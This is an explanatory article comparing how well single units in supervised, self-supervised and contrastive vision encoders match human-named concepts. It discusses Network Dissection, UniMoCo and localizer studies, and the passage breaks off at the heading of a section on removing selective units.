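# Do individual units match human concepts in self-supervised and contrastive vision models as they do in supervised classifiers?

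## Units, concepts and the ways a vision model can be trained

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, which other programs can use to classify the picture, find similar ones or outline the objects in it. The picture passes through many layers, each of which produces its own numbers. In encoders trained on labelled photographs, researchers have found that some of these numbers each rise when the picture contains one recognisable thing, such as a lamp, a dog's head or a striped texture. Researchers disagree about whether the same happens in encoders trained without class labels.

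A supervised classifier is trained to predict labels that people have given to images. For a photograph labelled "dog", training adjusts the network until its output for "dog" is the highest. A self-supervised model trains on a task made from the images themselves. One common version takes two random crops from the photograph, perhaps the dog's head in one and its hindquarters with some lawn in the other, and supplies only the fact that both came from the same photograph. Neither crop is labelled as a dog, and the photograph isn't linked to any other photograph of a dog. If a unit in the self-supervised model still responds to dogs and to little else, labels cannot be the reason.

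### Units and concepts

A convolutional network, the usual design for vision in the 2010s, slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, its activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. A filter and its map make up a channel, which counts as one unit. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a much-studied early network, has 256 units. ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, ends with 2,048, and averaging each map over all positions gives the 2,048 numbers that usually serve as its representation of an image. Because each map keeps the layout of the image, laying it over the image shows where the unit responded.

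A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector called a token. An additional "class token" gathers information from the whole image. It keeps this name in self-supervised models, although no class is attached to it there. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) uses several models, including ViT-B/16, which represents a standard picture as 197 tokens of 768 coordinates each and updates them in 12 successive blocks. Every block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network), which processes each token separately. Skip connections add the result of each part to the vector that came in, so the 768 coordinates hold a running sum.

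Units can therefore be looked for in two different places, the hidden layer of the MLP and the output of the block. The MLP first expands the token, typically fourfold to 3,072 numbers called hidden units, and passes each through a nonlinearity, a function that squashes negative values to roughly zero. A linear map then mixes them back down to 768 numbers, and the sum goes on to the next block. The coordinates of the block's output are therefore weighted sums to which no nonlinearity applies at that point. This makes the hidden units the closer match to convolutional channels, each of which normally also passes through a nonlinearity. Papers call both hidden units and output coordinates "neurons", but a result about one may not hold for the other.

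In this field, a concept is any property of images that people can name: a colour, texture, part, object, scene or activity. Concept alignment is the degree to which one unit's activity matches the presence of one concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set out to measure it. A unit that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to everything else aligns well with "dog". A unit that responds to dogs, car wheels and lace aligns poorly with each of the three, however strongly it responds. A unit is a detector for a concept if its alignment with that concept passes a stated threshold.

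### Labels and pretext tasks

A classifier ends in a layer with one output per class. A function called the softmax converts these outputs into probabilities that add up to one, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\text{correct}}$$

When a classifier gives the correct label, "dog", a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36, and at 0.95 it is 0.05. The label provides category information directly, but only a small amount. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) gives 10 bits for a label drawn from 1,024 categories, compared with thousands of bits for the image. The output units match the classes by construction, so the units of interest are in the hidden layers, where the loss doesn't specify which unit should respond to what.

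Pretext tasks, the early form of self-supervision, still train a network to predict a label, but the label is computed from the image. The network must restore the colours of a grey picture, put shuffled tiles back in order, predict how far a picture has been rotated, or locate one patch relative to another. These tasks supply no categories, so the network can learn about categories only where that helps with the task. It is easier to tell that a dog is upside down if the network detects heads and feet, whereas colouring a lawn may need only a texture.

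### Contrastive training

Contrastive training brings matching pairs together in the embedding space, the space of output vectors, and keeps other items apart. The best-known recipe is SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It makes two altered copies ("views") of every image in a batch by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two views of one image are a positive pair, and all the other views in the batch serve as negatives. The loss is a version of InfoNCE, which van den Oord and his co-authors had introduced. For a view with embedding $z$, a partner $z^+$ and negatives $z^-_1, \dots, z^-_M$,

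$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^+)/\tau) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^-_m)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and $\tau$ is a "temperature" that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The fraction is again a softmax probability. The loss is thus ordinary cross-entropy for the task of picking the true partner out of a line-up.

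Suppose the view shows a dog. Its partner has similarity 0.8, and the three negatives are a different dog at 0.6, a lamp at 0.1 and a beach at −0.2. With $\tau = 0.1$, the four exponentials are about 2,981, 403, 2.7 and 0.1. The true partner gets a probability of 0.88, so the loss is 0.13. Nearly all of the remaining probability goes to the other dog. If training lowers that dog's similarity to 0.3, the loss drops below 0.01, whereas moving the lamp or the beach would change almost nothing. With $\tau = 0.5$, the negatives are weighted more evenly, and the other dog accounts for about 64 per cent of their total weight instead of 99.

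So the objective contains no category information, and in this example it works against the category, because it pushes two dogs apart. The network still learns features that separate categories. A linear classifier trained on the frozen features of SimCLR's ResNet-50 reached 69.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of 1,000 object classes, and a network four times as wide reached 76.5 per cent, level with a supervised ResNet-50. The alterations probably explain part of this. The network has to match two crops of one photograph despite differences in framing and colour, and the object's identity is among the things that stay the same. Chen and colleagues found that cropping alone did much worse, and suspected that the network could then match crops by their colour histograms. The choice of alterations therefore also affects which concepts are useful to represent, since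 representing "red" is of little use in an embedding that must ignore colour.

The training data may be another part of the explanation. People collected ImageNet's pictures by category name, and most pictures centre on one object, so two crops of the same picture often show the same object. A model trained without labels still benefits from this selection.

### Matching views without negatives

Some methods drop the negatives, and then need another safeguard against collapse, the trivial solution in which every image gets the same embedding. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, take the two views of each image in a batch and compute the correlation $C_{ij}$ between coordinate $i$ of the first view's embedding and coordinate $j$ of the second's. The loss is

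$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is small when each coordinate agrees across the two views, and the second when different coordinates are uncorrelated. Both are necessary. In a shorter training run, accuracy under a linear classifier was 71.4 per cent with the full loss, 57.3 with the first sum alone and 0.1 with the second alone. As in SimCLR, the only information supplied is which views belong together. But this loss depends on individual coordinates, whereas InfoNCE depends only on similarities between whole vectors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* that InfoNCE therefore does not change if all the embeddings are rotated together.

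DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, uses self-distillation. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, process different crops of one image. The teacher gets only large crops, the student small ones as well. Each produces a probability distribution over $K$ outputs, and the student trains to reproduce the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{\text{teacher}}(k) \log P_{\text{student}}(k)$$

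The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's and are not trained directly. Centring and sharpening the teacher's output together prevent collapse. Centring subtracts a running mean so that no single output dominates, and sharpening uses a low temperature to keep the distribution from going flat. The loss has the form of classification into $K$ classes that nobody has defined or named. These classes may coincide with human categories, but the method does not require them to.

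Its successor, DINOv2, adds a second, patch-level loss, in which the student has to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. How the training data was assembled matters more here. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) started with 1.2 billion web images, retrieved those that an earlier self-supervised network placed near images from curated collections, including ImageNet, and ended with 142 million. The training used no labels, but the selection of images reflected human decisions about which categories deserve a collection. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of these methods, rates data quality as even more important for performance than data size. The smaller DINOv2 models learned from a larger, already trained DINOv2 model, so their units may reflect that teacher as well as the training objective.

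### Masked autoencoding

He, Chen and colleagues (2021) went back to reconstruction in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. Their method, MAE, removes 75 per cent of an image's patches at random and runs the encoder on the rest. A second, smaller transformer, the decoder, then predicts the missing pixels. Because so many patches are missing, copying from neighbouring patches is not enough to predict them. The loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches only.

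MAE's objective is the furthest of these from categories. Its target is pixel values, including fine texture that has no bearing on what the object is. It never compares two images or requires two views of one image to agree. The encoder learns about dogs only because this helps fill in the missing parts of dog images.

### Image-text contrast

CLIP, from OpenAI, applies the contrastive loss to images and their captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on batches of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. Each batch has $N^2$ possible combinations of image and caption. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the others, using one cross-entropy loss for choosing the caption given the image and another for choosing the image given the caption.

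CLIP has no list of classes, but its captions are full of concept names because of how the data was collected. The 400 million image-text pairs came from a search for texts containing any of 500,000 queries: frequent words in English Wikipedia, common two-word phrases, titles of popular articles, and entries in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet took its classes. Each query could contribute at most 20,000 pairs, which kept common words from crowding out rare ones. Photographs of two different dogs will often both have captions containing "dog", which gives CLIP a training signal to represent them similarly that SimCLR lacks. Radford and colleagues note that researchers have described such training as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. For questions about concepts, it is safest to treat CLIP as separate from both classifiers and image-only models.

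### The part that is missing after training

Most of these methods do not compute the loss on the layer that people later study. SimCLR passes the encoder's output $h$ through a projection head, a small network with one hidden layer, and computes the loss on the result. After training, users discard the head and keep $h$. Chen and colleagues found that classifying ImageNet images from $h$ was more than ten percentage points more accurate than from the head's output. To find out why, they trained small networks to identify how an image had been altered. These networks identified rotation correctly in 67.6 per cent of cases from $h$, but in only 25.6 per cent from the head's output, where guessing gives 25. Much of the invariance that the loss rewards arises in the head, so $h$ keeps information that the loss would otherwise remove. *An Empirical Study on Improving SimCLR's Nonlinear Projection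 Head* (2024) also concludes, from a survey of the literature, that such heads improve the encoder and that nonlinear heads do so far more than linear ones.

The encoder's last layer is at a different distance from the loss in each model, and this matters when studying its units. Barlow Twins decorrelates the coordinates of the embedding, three layers after the encoder's output $h$, so its loss guarantees nothing about the units of $h$. CLIP has only a linear projection after the encoder, while MAE by default has a decoder of eight transformer blocks. When He and colleagues cut MAE's decoder from eight blocks to one, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the encoder fell from 73.5 to 65.5 per cent, apparently because the encoder's own last layers then had to specialise in reconstruction.

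### Decoding, alignment and use

The usual test of an encoder is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on all of a layer's activations while the network stays frozen. A good score for "dog" means that some weighted sum of the units separates dogs from everything else, but it doesn't show that any single unit does. For example, suppose a layer has two units, $u_1 = d + b$ and $u_2 = d - b$, where $d$ is 1 for pictures with a dog and 0 otherwise, and $b$ varies between −3 and 3 with the brightness of the background. Each unit alone mostly tracks the background, but their sum is exactly $2d$, so a linear probe can detect dogs perfectly. Inferring decodability from alignment is safer, since a unit that tracks dogs closely makes dogs easy to decode from the layer. Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's coordinates in a real network and confirmed that the units' alignment with concepts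 can change without changing what a linear probe can decode.

How well a model's features can be decoded also depends on the decoder. MAE scores 73.5 per cent with a linear probe, but 79.1 per cent when half of its last block is retrained, which amounts to using a small nonlinear classifier. MoCo v3, a contrastive model, scores higher than MAE with a linear probe but lower once at least one full block is retrained. Van den Oord and colleagues had found a similar effect in speech, where adding a single hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy in recognising speech sounds from 64.6 to 72.5 per cent. A low linear-probe score for MAE is therefore poor evidence that it has no representation of objects.

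Decoding and alignment do not show whether the model uses the unit. Testing that requires an intervention, such as setting the unit to zero and measuring what changes. Little changes if an aligned unit has near-duplicates or if later layers give it hardly any weight. In a classifier, an experimenter can measure the change in the probability of a class such as "dog". A self-supervised encoder has no such output, and the head used for its training task has usually been removed. An experimenter has to restore the head and measure the training loss, or train a new classifier on top of the encoder and measure the effect on that. A unit may matter for one of these measures and not for the other.

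## The view that labels produce concept-aligned units

The evidence that labels produce concept-aligned units comes largely from one comparison. In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared fifteen networks of nearly the same design, some trained as classifiers and others on self-supervised pretext tasks. They measured each network's interpretability by counting the concepts for which it had a detector, and the classifiers scored much higher. On the project's website, they concluded that no self-supervised task "approaches interpretability from supervision by ImageNet or Places". Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) added two more self-supervised networks in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* and found the same pattern.

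### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Network Dissection treats a unit as a rough way of outlining one kind of thing in pictures, and measures how well its outlines match human ones. To get the human outlines, Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one called Broden, which by their count has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. There are 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words appear in two categories. Objects include sky, grass and sea as well as cars and dogs. Most labels mark particular pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A program added the colour labels, giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names. Labels can overlap, so a pixel on a black cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

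The procedure for a unit $k$ has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image $\mathbf{x}$ through the network and record the unit's activation map for each.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit's activation $a_k$ exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions, counting all positions in all images: $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotated image by interpolating between neighbouring values, and mark the region where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. This region is the unit's mask, $M_k(\mathbf{x})$.
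4. For every concept $c$, compare the mask with $L_c(\mathbf{x})$, the region that carries the label $c$, over all the images together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(k, c) = \frac{\text{sum over images of the area inside both regions}}{\text{sum over images of the area inside at least one of them}}$$

5. Take the concept with the highest IoU. If the score is above 0.04, the unit is a detector for that concept.

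The sums in step 4 leave out images that have no label from the concept's category, since an image without texture labels can't be used to check how well a unit matches a texture. A unit that scores above 0.04 for several concepts counts only for the one with the highest score. Ten units that all detect sky add ten to a layer's number of detectors but only one to its number of unique detectors.

The threshold in step 2 is relative to each unit's own responses, so a unit with weak responses overall gets as much mask area as a unit with strong ones. The threshold is also strict, and when Zhou and colleagues loosened it, more units matched general concepts such as colours and textures. For example, with a loose threshold, "brown" was the best match for both a unit that responds to paintings and one that responds to horses.

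An IoU of 0.04 looks very low, but the strict threshold limits how high the score can go. Suppose a unit's mask covers 0.5 per cent of the image area and dogs cover 5 per cent. Even if the whole mask falls on dogs, the IoU is only 0.5 / 5 = 0.10. If a fraction $f$ of the mask falls on dogs, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{0.5f}{5.5 - 0.5f}$$

and this reaches 0.04 when $f$ is about 0.42. A mask scattered at random would have 5 per cent of its area on dogs, so the unit has to do more than eight times better than chance, though more than half of its mask can still lie on other things. The requirement changes with the size of the concept. For one that covers 0.5 per cent of the area, 8 per cent of the mask is enough. A concept that covers more than 12.5 per cent can never have a detector, because 0.5 / 12.5 is exactly 0.04.

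These figures are simplified by treating the mask as 0.5 per cent of the images that enter the sum, when the procedure sets it at 0.5 per cent of all of Broden. Texture images make up roughly a tenth of Broden, so a unit that responds only to textures would cover about 5 per cent of those images, and its possible scores would be quite different.

Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection's labels with human raters, using an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs labelled by type of scene. The raters could describe a meaning for 194 of the 256 units in conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For these units, a second group of raters accepted the human descriptions in 91 per cent of cases and Network Dissection's labels in 71 per cent. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown of the 71 per cent figure, raters accepted the automatic label for 75 per cent of the object units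 but only 39 per cent of the 23 texture units. Counts of texture detectors are therefore less reliable than counts of object detectors, and most of the detectors in the self-supervised networks were texture detectors.

### Classifiers and pretext-task networks compared

Bau and colleagues compared fifteen networks, all AlexNets or close relatives, at conv5. Four were classifiers trained on ImageNet, Places205, Places365, or a mixture of ImageNet and Places images. One was untrained, with random weights. The other ten were trained on self-supervised tasks. Four of these tasks use single photographs: patch placement, jigsaws, colouring, and predicting some of an image's channels from the others. The other six use video or a moving camera, and include putting frames in order, tracking a patch from frame to frame, and predicting the ambient sound that goes with a frame.

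Training on Places365 gave the most unique detectors. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Exact unit counts are hard to read from the published charts, but MIT CSAIL also issued a report on each network, with the totals as its title. The report on the sound network is *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The reports on two networks trained on camera movement are *60/256 units covering 16 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* ("learning by moving") and *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* ("egomotion"). The Places205 classifier has reports from different points in its training, including *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, after 12,164 steps, and *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, after 1.2 million. Slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, give the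 object detectors of two other classifiers.

| Training of the AlexNet | Detectors among the 256 units | Unique detectors | Object detectors | Unique object detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 labels | – | – | 81 | 40 |
| ImageNet labels | – | – | 49 | 21 |
| Places205 labels, 1.2 million steps | 102 | 64 | – | – |
| Places205 labels, 12,164 steps | 88 | 29 | – | – |
| Predicting sound | 48 | 21 | 7 | 5 |
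| Learning by moving | 60 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Egomotion | 37 | 13 | 2 | 1 |

The fully trained classifier has fewer than twice as many detector units as the learning-by-moving network, but four times as many unique detectors. It trained for four times as long as the version Bau and colleagues used as their baseline, which may slightly exaggerate its advantage. Many of the learning-by-moving network's units duplicate one another. At least ten detect the texture "lined", and its nine object detectors are for sky, grass, sea and road, large background areas that a network could plausibly recognise by texture alone.

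Of the self-supervised networks, the sound network has units that detect the concepts most similar to those found in the classifiers. Besides units for trees, grass, sea and mountains, it has two for cars, two for heads and one for hair. The jigsaw network also has some part and object detectors, including one for heads. But the scores are modest. The best car unit in the sound network has an IoU of 0.063, compared with 0.13 for a car unit in the Places365 classifier and 0.19 for one in the Places205 classifier. Zhou and colleagues' slides also show a head unit and a tree unit from the colouring network, but their IoUs of 0.038 and 0.039 are below the 0.04 threshold for a detector. The same network has a unit for the texture "banded" with an IoU of 0.13.

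Some of this could be chance, since the comparison includes only one trained network per pretext task. The effect of chance is probably small, because when Bau and colleagues retrained the Places205 classifier from several random starting points, the number of detectors hardly changed. They also report that moving the 0.04 cut-off changes the counts but leaves the ranking of the networks stable.

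### What the task requires

Bau and colleagues propose that units come to represent the concepts a network needs for its training task. Predicting the sound of a scene is easier for a network that can recognise people and cars, and solving a jigsaw is easier for one that represents how the parts of an object fit together. Textures may be enough for colouring and tracking. On this account, labels produce concept-aligned units because distinguishing a thousand categories or several hundred kinds of scene requires many concepts.

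The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from supervised classifiers. Places labels name scenes, such as "kitchen", "living room" and "coast", not objects. Yet the Places365 classifier has detectors for 40 different objects, while the ImageNet classifier, whose labels do name objects, has detectors for 21. Labels therefore don't simply produce hidden units that match the label names. Bau and colleagues suggest that because a scene consists of several objects, training a network to recognise scenes rewards it for detecting many of them.

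Zhou and colleagues also continued training an ImageNet classifier on Places365, and a Places365 classifier on ImageNet. In each case, slightly more than half of the 256 units kept their concept. In the network that moved to Places365, a unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog units became detectors for horses and for cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. In the network that moved to ImageNet, several units became dog detectors. Training clearly affects which concepts the units detect. But the switch changed the photographs as well as the labels, and ImageNet has a great many photographs of dogs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the photographs.

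The same group trained a ResNet-18, a small residual network, to help write captions for photographs, and it also developed many object detectors. People wrote the training captions, five for each image, and named objects freely. This result extends the argument from class labels to human descriptions in general, though the network wasn't an AlexNet and its counts aren't comparable with those in the table.

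The colouring network supports this view less than it first appears to. Bau and colleagues cite the fact that it has almost no colour detectors as an example of units reflecting the task, but the network's task is to predict colour. It more likely lacks colour detectors because its input is grey. The scoring also makes colour detectors rare in any network. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9 per cent of the area, and a unit would need roughly 74 per cent of its mask on that colour to reach an IoU of 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that even the Places205 classifier, which takes colour images as input, had detectors for only one colour.

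The hypothesis also doesn't explain why a single unit should represent a concept, although task demands can explain which concepts a network represents. If a task requires information about dogs, the layer has to carry it somewhere, but Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment showed that a combination of units can carry it as well as a single unit can.

The hypothesis as stated also does not favour labels as such, since it predicts object detectors wherever a task requires recognising objects. The sound network, which has car units and was trained without labels, fits that prediction. The claim that labels are necessary also assumes that no task made from images alone requires as many concepts as classification does. That was a fair description of the pretext tasks of 2015 to 2017, but it is an open question for contrastive training, because matching two crops of one photograph among thousands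 of others may require many concepts.

### Other differences between the networks

Bau and colleagues also tested whether networks with more detectors tend to have more useful features. They trained a linear probe on the last convolutional layer of each network and tested it on action40, a dataset of photographs of people doing forty activities, such as gardening and fishing. Accuracy tended to be higher in networks with more unique object detectors, and the label-trained and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters. Zhou and colleagues found the same two clusters on three other datasets, two of scenes and one of objects.

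The clusters fit the label view, but its main difficulty is that the comparison can't separate the effect of missing labels from the effect of weak features. The self-supervised networks had fewer object detectors, but they were also much worse at recognising things by any method. A network that represents horses poorly will have no horse unit, whether or not its training favours representing concepts in single units.

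Early in training, the Places205 classifier looked much like the learning-by-moving network, with many duplicate units for large areas of background. After 12,164 steps, it had gone through its 2.4 million photographs about 1.3 times. It already had 88 detector units, but they covered only 29 concepts, and 19 of them detected either grass or sky. By 1.2 million steps, the number of grass units had fallen from ten to six. Unit 2, for example, had switched from grass to trees. The resemblance between the two networks doesn't prove anything about the cause, but it suggests that a poor variety of detectors can be a sign that a network hasn't learned much yet, with or without labels.

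The training images also differed. Six of the ten tasks used video or a moving camera, whereas ImageNet and Places contain photographs that people selected and sorted by category. A network trained mostly on footage of roads has little chance to learn about lamps, even if the footage is labelled. The comparison did not isolate the effect of labels by training a classifier and a self-supervised network on the same images. The colouring network probably comes closest to such a test, but it also differs from the classifiers in taking grey images as input.

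The networks in the action40 test also differ in design. The supervised cluster includes deeper networks such as VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, while the self-supervised cluster consists of AlexNets. Depth and width have a large effect on the counts. According to Zhou and colleagues' slides, an AlexNet trained on ImageNet has detectors for 21 different objects, and a ResNet trained on the same data has detectors for 75. With Places, the number rises from 40 to 84. Part of this rise is due to size, since a ResNet-152 has eight times as many units in its last layer as an AlexNet, and Zhou and colleagues list a bias towards large networks among the weaknesses of the measure. The gap between the two sets of labels also shrinks, as Places has almost twice as many unique object detectors as ImageNet in AlexNet but only 12 per cent more in ResNet. If the gap between two kinds of labels can shrink that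 much with a better network, the gap between labels and no labels might shrink too.

Broden's limited vocabulary is a less convincing objection to the comparison. Its concepts are English words, so the count leaves out units that respond reliably to things people have no word for. Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room as an example. Self-supervised networks may well have more of these units, because their training doesn't use words. However, a unit tuned to an unnamed pattern doesn't match a human concept, however consistent it is, and matching human concepts is what the comparison is about. The objection is stronger against the broader term "interpretability", which Bau and colleagues use for the same count.

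### The procedure applied to a contrastive network

A better test would use a self-supervised network that is good at recognition, has the same design as the classifier, and was trained on the same photographs. *UniMoCo* (Dai, Cai and colleagues, 2021) carried out such a test. It builds on MoCo v2, a contrastive method that works much like SimCLR but takes its negatives from a queue of 65,536 stored embeddings instead of the current batch. UniMoCo can also use labels: when an image has one, all the images in the queue with the same label count as positives, along with the altered copy of the image itself. With no labels, the method is identical to MoCo v2.

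This let them vary the share of labelled images while keeping nearly everything else the same. They compared ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet using 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100 per cent of the labels, along with a ResNet-50 trained as an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy. They ran Network Dissection on the last convolutional stage of each network.

The total number of detectors rose steadily with the share of labels. But even without labels, MoCo v2 had more detectors than the ordinary classifier. The number of unique detectors showed no clear trend and was highest with 10 per cent of the labels. Dai and colleagues conclude that supervision is "not a determining factor" in the number of unique detectors.

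This comparison avoids the most obvious weaknesses of the 2017 one, and its result removes most of the support for the claim that labels are necessary. The link that Bau and colleagues saw between detectors and accuracy also fails to hold here. The classifier has fewer detectors than MoCo v2, although a linear probe reaches 76.5 per cent on ImageNet with the classifier and 71.1 per cent with MoCo v2. The contrastive network trained with all the labels has more detectors than either and reaches 76.4 per cent, almost the same as the classifier. The choice of loss therefore seems to affect the total number of detectors at least as much as the labels do.

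The study is a single preprint, apparently with one network for each setting, and dissection was a side experiment. The contrastive networks trained for 800 passes through ImageNet, several times what is usual for a supervised ResNet-50, and the longer training may explain some of the extra detectors. Extra detectors can also be duplicates, as in the learning-by-moving network, so the count of unique detectors matters more than the total. Dai and colleagues are wary of the unique count because they suspect that many ResNet-50 units detect several concepts at once. If so, crediting each unit only with its best match would miss some of the concepts the layer detects.

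Similar tests of other methods from the same years are hard to find. No one seems to have published a repeat of the IoU procedure on SimCLR, BYOL (which matches views without negatives) or SwAV (which matches the cluster assignments of two views). The MoCo v2 findings about labels may therefore not hold for every kind of self-supervised training, and the pretext tasks of 2017 already differed considerably from one another.

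## The view that contrastive training on images alone produces them too

Most of the evidence that units can align with concepts without labels comes from neuroscientists who study human vision, though the dissection of MoCo v2 also supports it. Brain scans show areas of the visual cortex that respond more strongly to one kind of picture than to others. The fusiform face area responds most to faces, the parahippocampal place area to scenes, and other areas to bodies or written words. Some researchers think these areas exist because the brain has separate machinery for separate purposes, such as recognising people and finding the way. Others think a general learning process would produce them from ordinary visual experience. Researchers can test this second idea with a network trained on unlabelled photographs, because nothing in its training singles out faces or scenes.

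Neuroscientists who run such tests want to know whether training without labels is enough to produce selective units. They mostly compare self-supervised networks with untrained networks and human brains, and only some include a supervised classifier.

### Categories in a contrastive network's embedding

*A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* (Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) introduced a contrastive method called instance-prototype contrastive learning (IPCL). IPCL makes five altered copies of each photograph, and an AlexNet turns each copy into an embedding of 128 numbers. Training moves the five embeddings towards their average, the "prototype", and away from the embeddings of the 4,096 most recent images.

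To see whether categories had formed, they gave each test image the most common label among its 200 nearest neighbours, weighting closer neighbours more heavily. The label was right for 37.3 per cent of images, compared with 58.8 per cent for a classifier of the same design and 3.5 per cent for an untrained network. Training without labels therefore places photographs of the same kind of thing near one another, though less reliably than training with labels.

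Konkle and Alvarez also used the networks to predict which objects evoke similar activity in the human visual cortex. In 56 of 60 comparisons, IPCL's predictions were better than a classifier's or not significantly different, and no classifier was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Replacing ImageNet with photographs of scenes, or with a mixture of objects, faces and scenes, hardly changed the result. So at least the match with the brain doesn't depend on ImageNet's selection of object-centred photographs.

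All of this evidence is about whole layers, because the predictions used weighted sums of units. Finding out whether single units respond selectively to faces or other categories requires testing each unit.

### The localizer procedure

Researchers use a functional localizer to find the face area in a person's brain. They show the person several kinds of pictures and look for the points that respond more to faces than to the other kinds. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, applied this method to the units of a network. Their pictures came from a standard set for brain scanning, with 288 greyscale images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, and 144 scrambled images.

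They recorded every unit's response to every image, and compared faces with each of the other categories in turn. Each comparison was a t-test, which divides the difference between two average responses by the random error to be expected in it. For two groups of $n$ images whose responses have a standard deviation of $s$,

$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{faces}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s\sqrt{2/n}}$$

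A unit counts as face-selective only if its response to faces is significantly higher in every comparison, after correction for the large number of tests. Units selective for scenes, bodies or words must pass the corresponding tests, so no unit can belong to two groups.

The test can pass units with only a weak preference for a category. With 288 images in each group, $t$ is 12 times the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. A difference of a fifth of a standard deviation therefore gives a $t$ of 2.4, which can be significant. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, such a unit responds more to a random face than to a random object only 56 per cent of the time. Category selectivity requires a difference between averages, which is a looser requirement than the overlap with outlined regions in Network Dissection.

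A unit's preference might also depend on an incidental property of the images, such as their contrast. Prince and colleagues therefore tested the selected units on a second set of 400 colour images, 80 from each of the five categories. This set included varied objects, whereas the objects in the original set were all cars and guitars. They also tried requiring a unit's average response to its preferred category to be at least twice its response to each of the others. This criterion selected more units in some layers and fewer in others, but the units it selected had very similar average responses to the colour images.

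The counts also depend on how a unit is defined. Prince and colleagues treated every position in a channel's activation map as a separate unit, so a channel in AlexNet's conv5, whose map has 13 by 13 positions, contributes 169 units instead of one. This doesn't affect fc6, the layer after the convolutional ones, because its 4,096 units have no maps.

### Selective units in a self-supervised AlexNet

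Prince and colleagues mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet with Barlow Twins. They found selective units in every layer, and both the share of these units and the strength of their preferences grew with depth. The rank correlation with layer depth was 0.81 for the share of selective units and 0.92 for their average $t$. *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (2025) reports that the share of selective units also grows with depth in a purely visual ResNet.

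In fc6, 35.7 per cent of the units, or nearly 1,500, were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 14.6 per cent in an untrained AlexNet. The selective units had an average $t$ of 13.4 in the trained network and 6.6 in the untrained one. On the same bell-curve assumption, a typical selective unit responds more to a random picture from its preferred category than to one from another category about 79 per cent of the time in the trained network and 65 per cent in the untrained one. Only the trained network's units kept their preferences on the colour images.

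Barlow Twins is an odd choice for an argument about contrastive training, since it has no negatives. Prince and colleagues call it contrastive because its loss keeps the coordinates of the embedding distinct from one another, and because the resulting representations distinguish individual images. But a loss that acts on individual coordinates might itself favour selectivity in single units. Their second self-supervised AlexNet is therefore important, because it was trained with IPCL, which compares whole embeddings and does push images apart. It also had units selective for each domain, though fewer for bodies.

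A supervised AlexNet also had units selective for all four domains. The article's text does not give their percentages but refers to a supplementary chart. Comparing the percentages would not isolate the effect of labels, because the classifier was a ready-made AlexNet that lacked the self-supervised network's normalisation layers and was trained differently. Prince and colleagues regard classification into 1,000 categories as "richly contrastive" too, because it also requires a network to tell many images apart. If so, their explanation covers supervised classifiers as well. The experiment supports the claim that labels are unnecessary for such units, but it does not show that contrastive losses are better at producing them.

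### Removing the selective units

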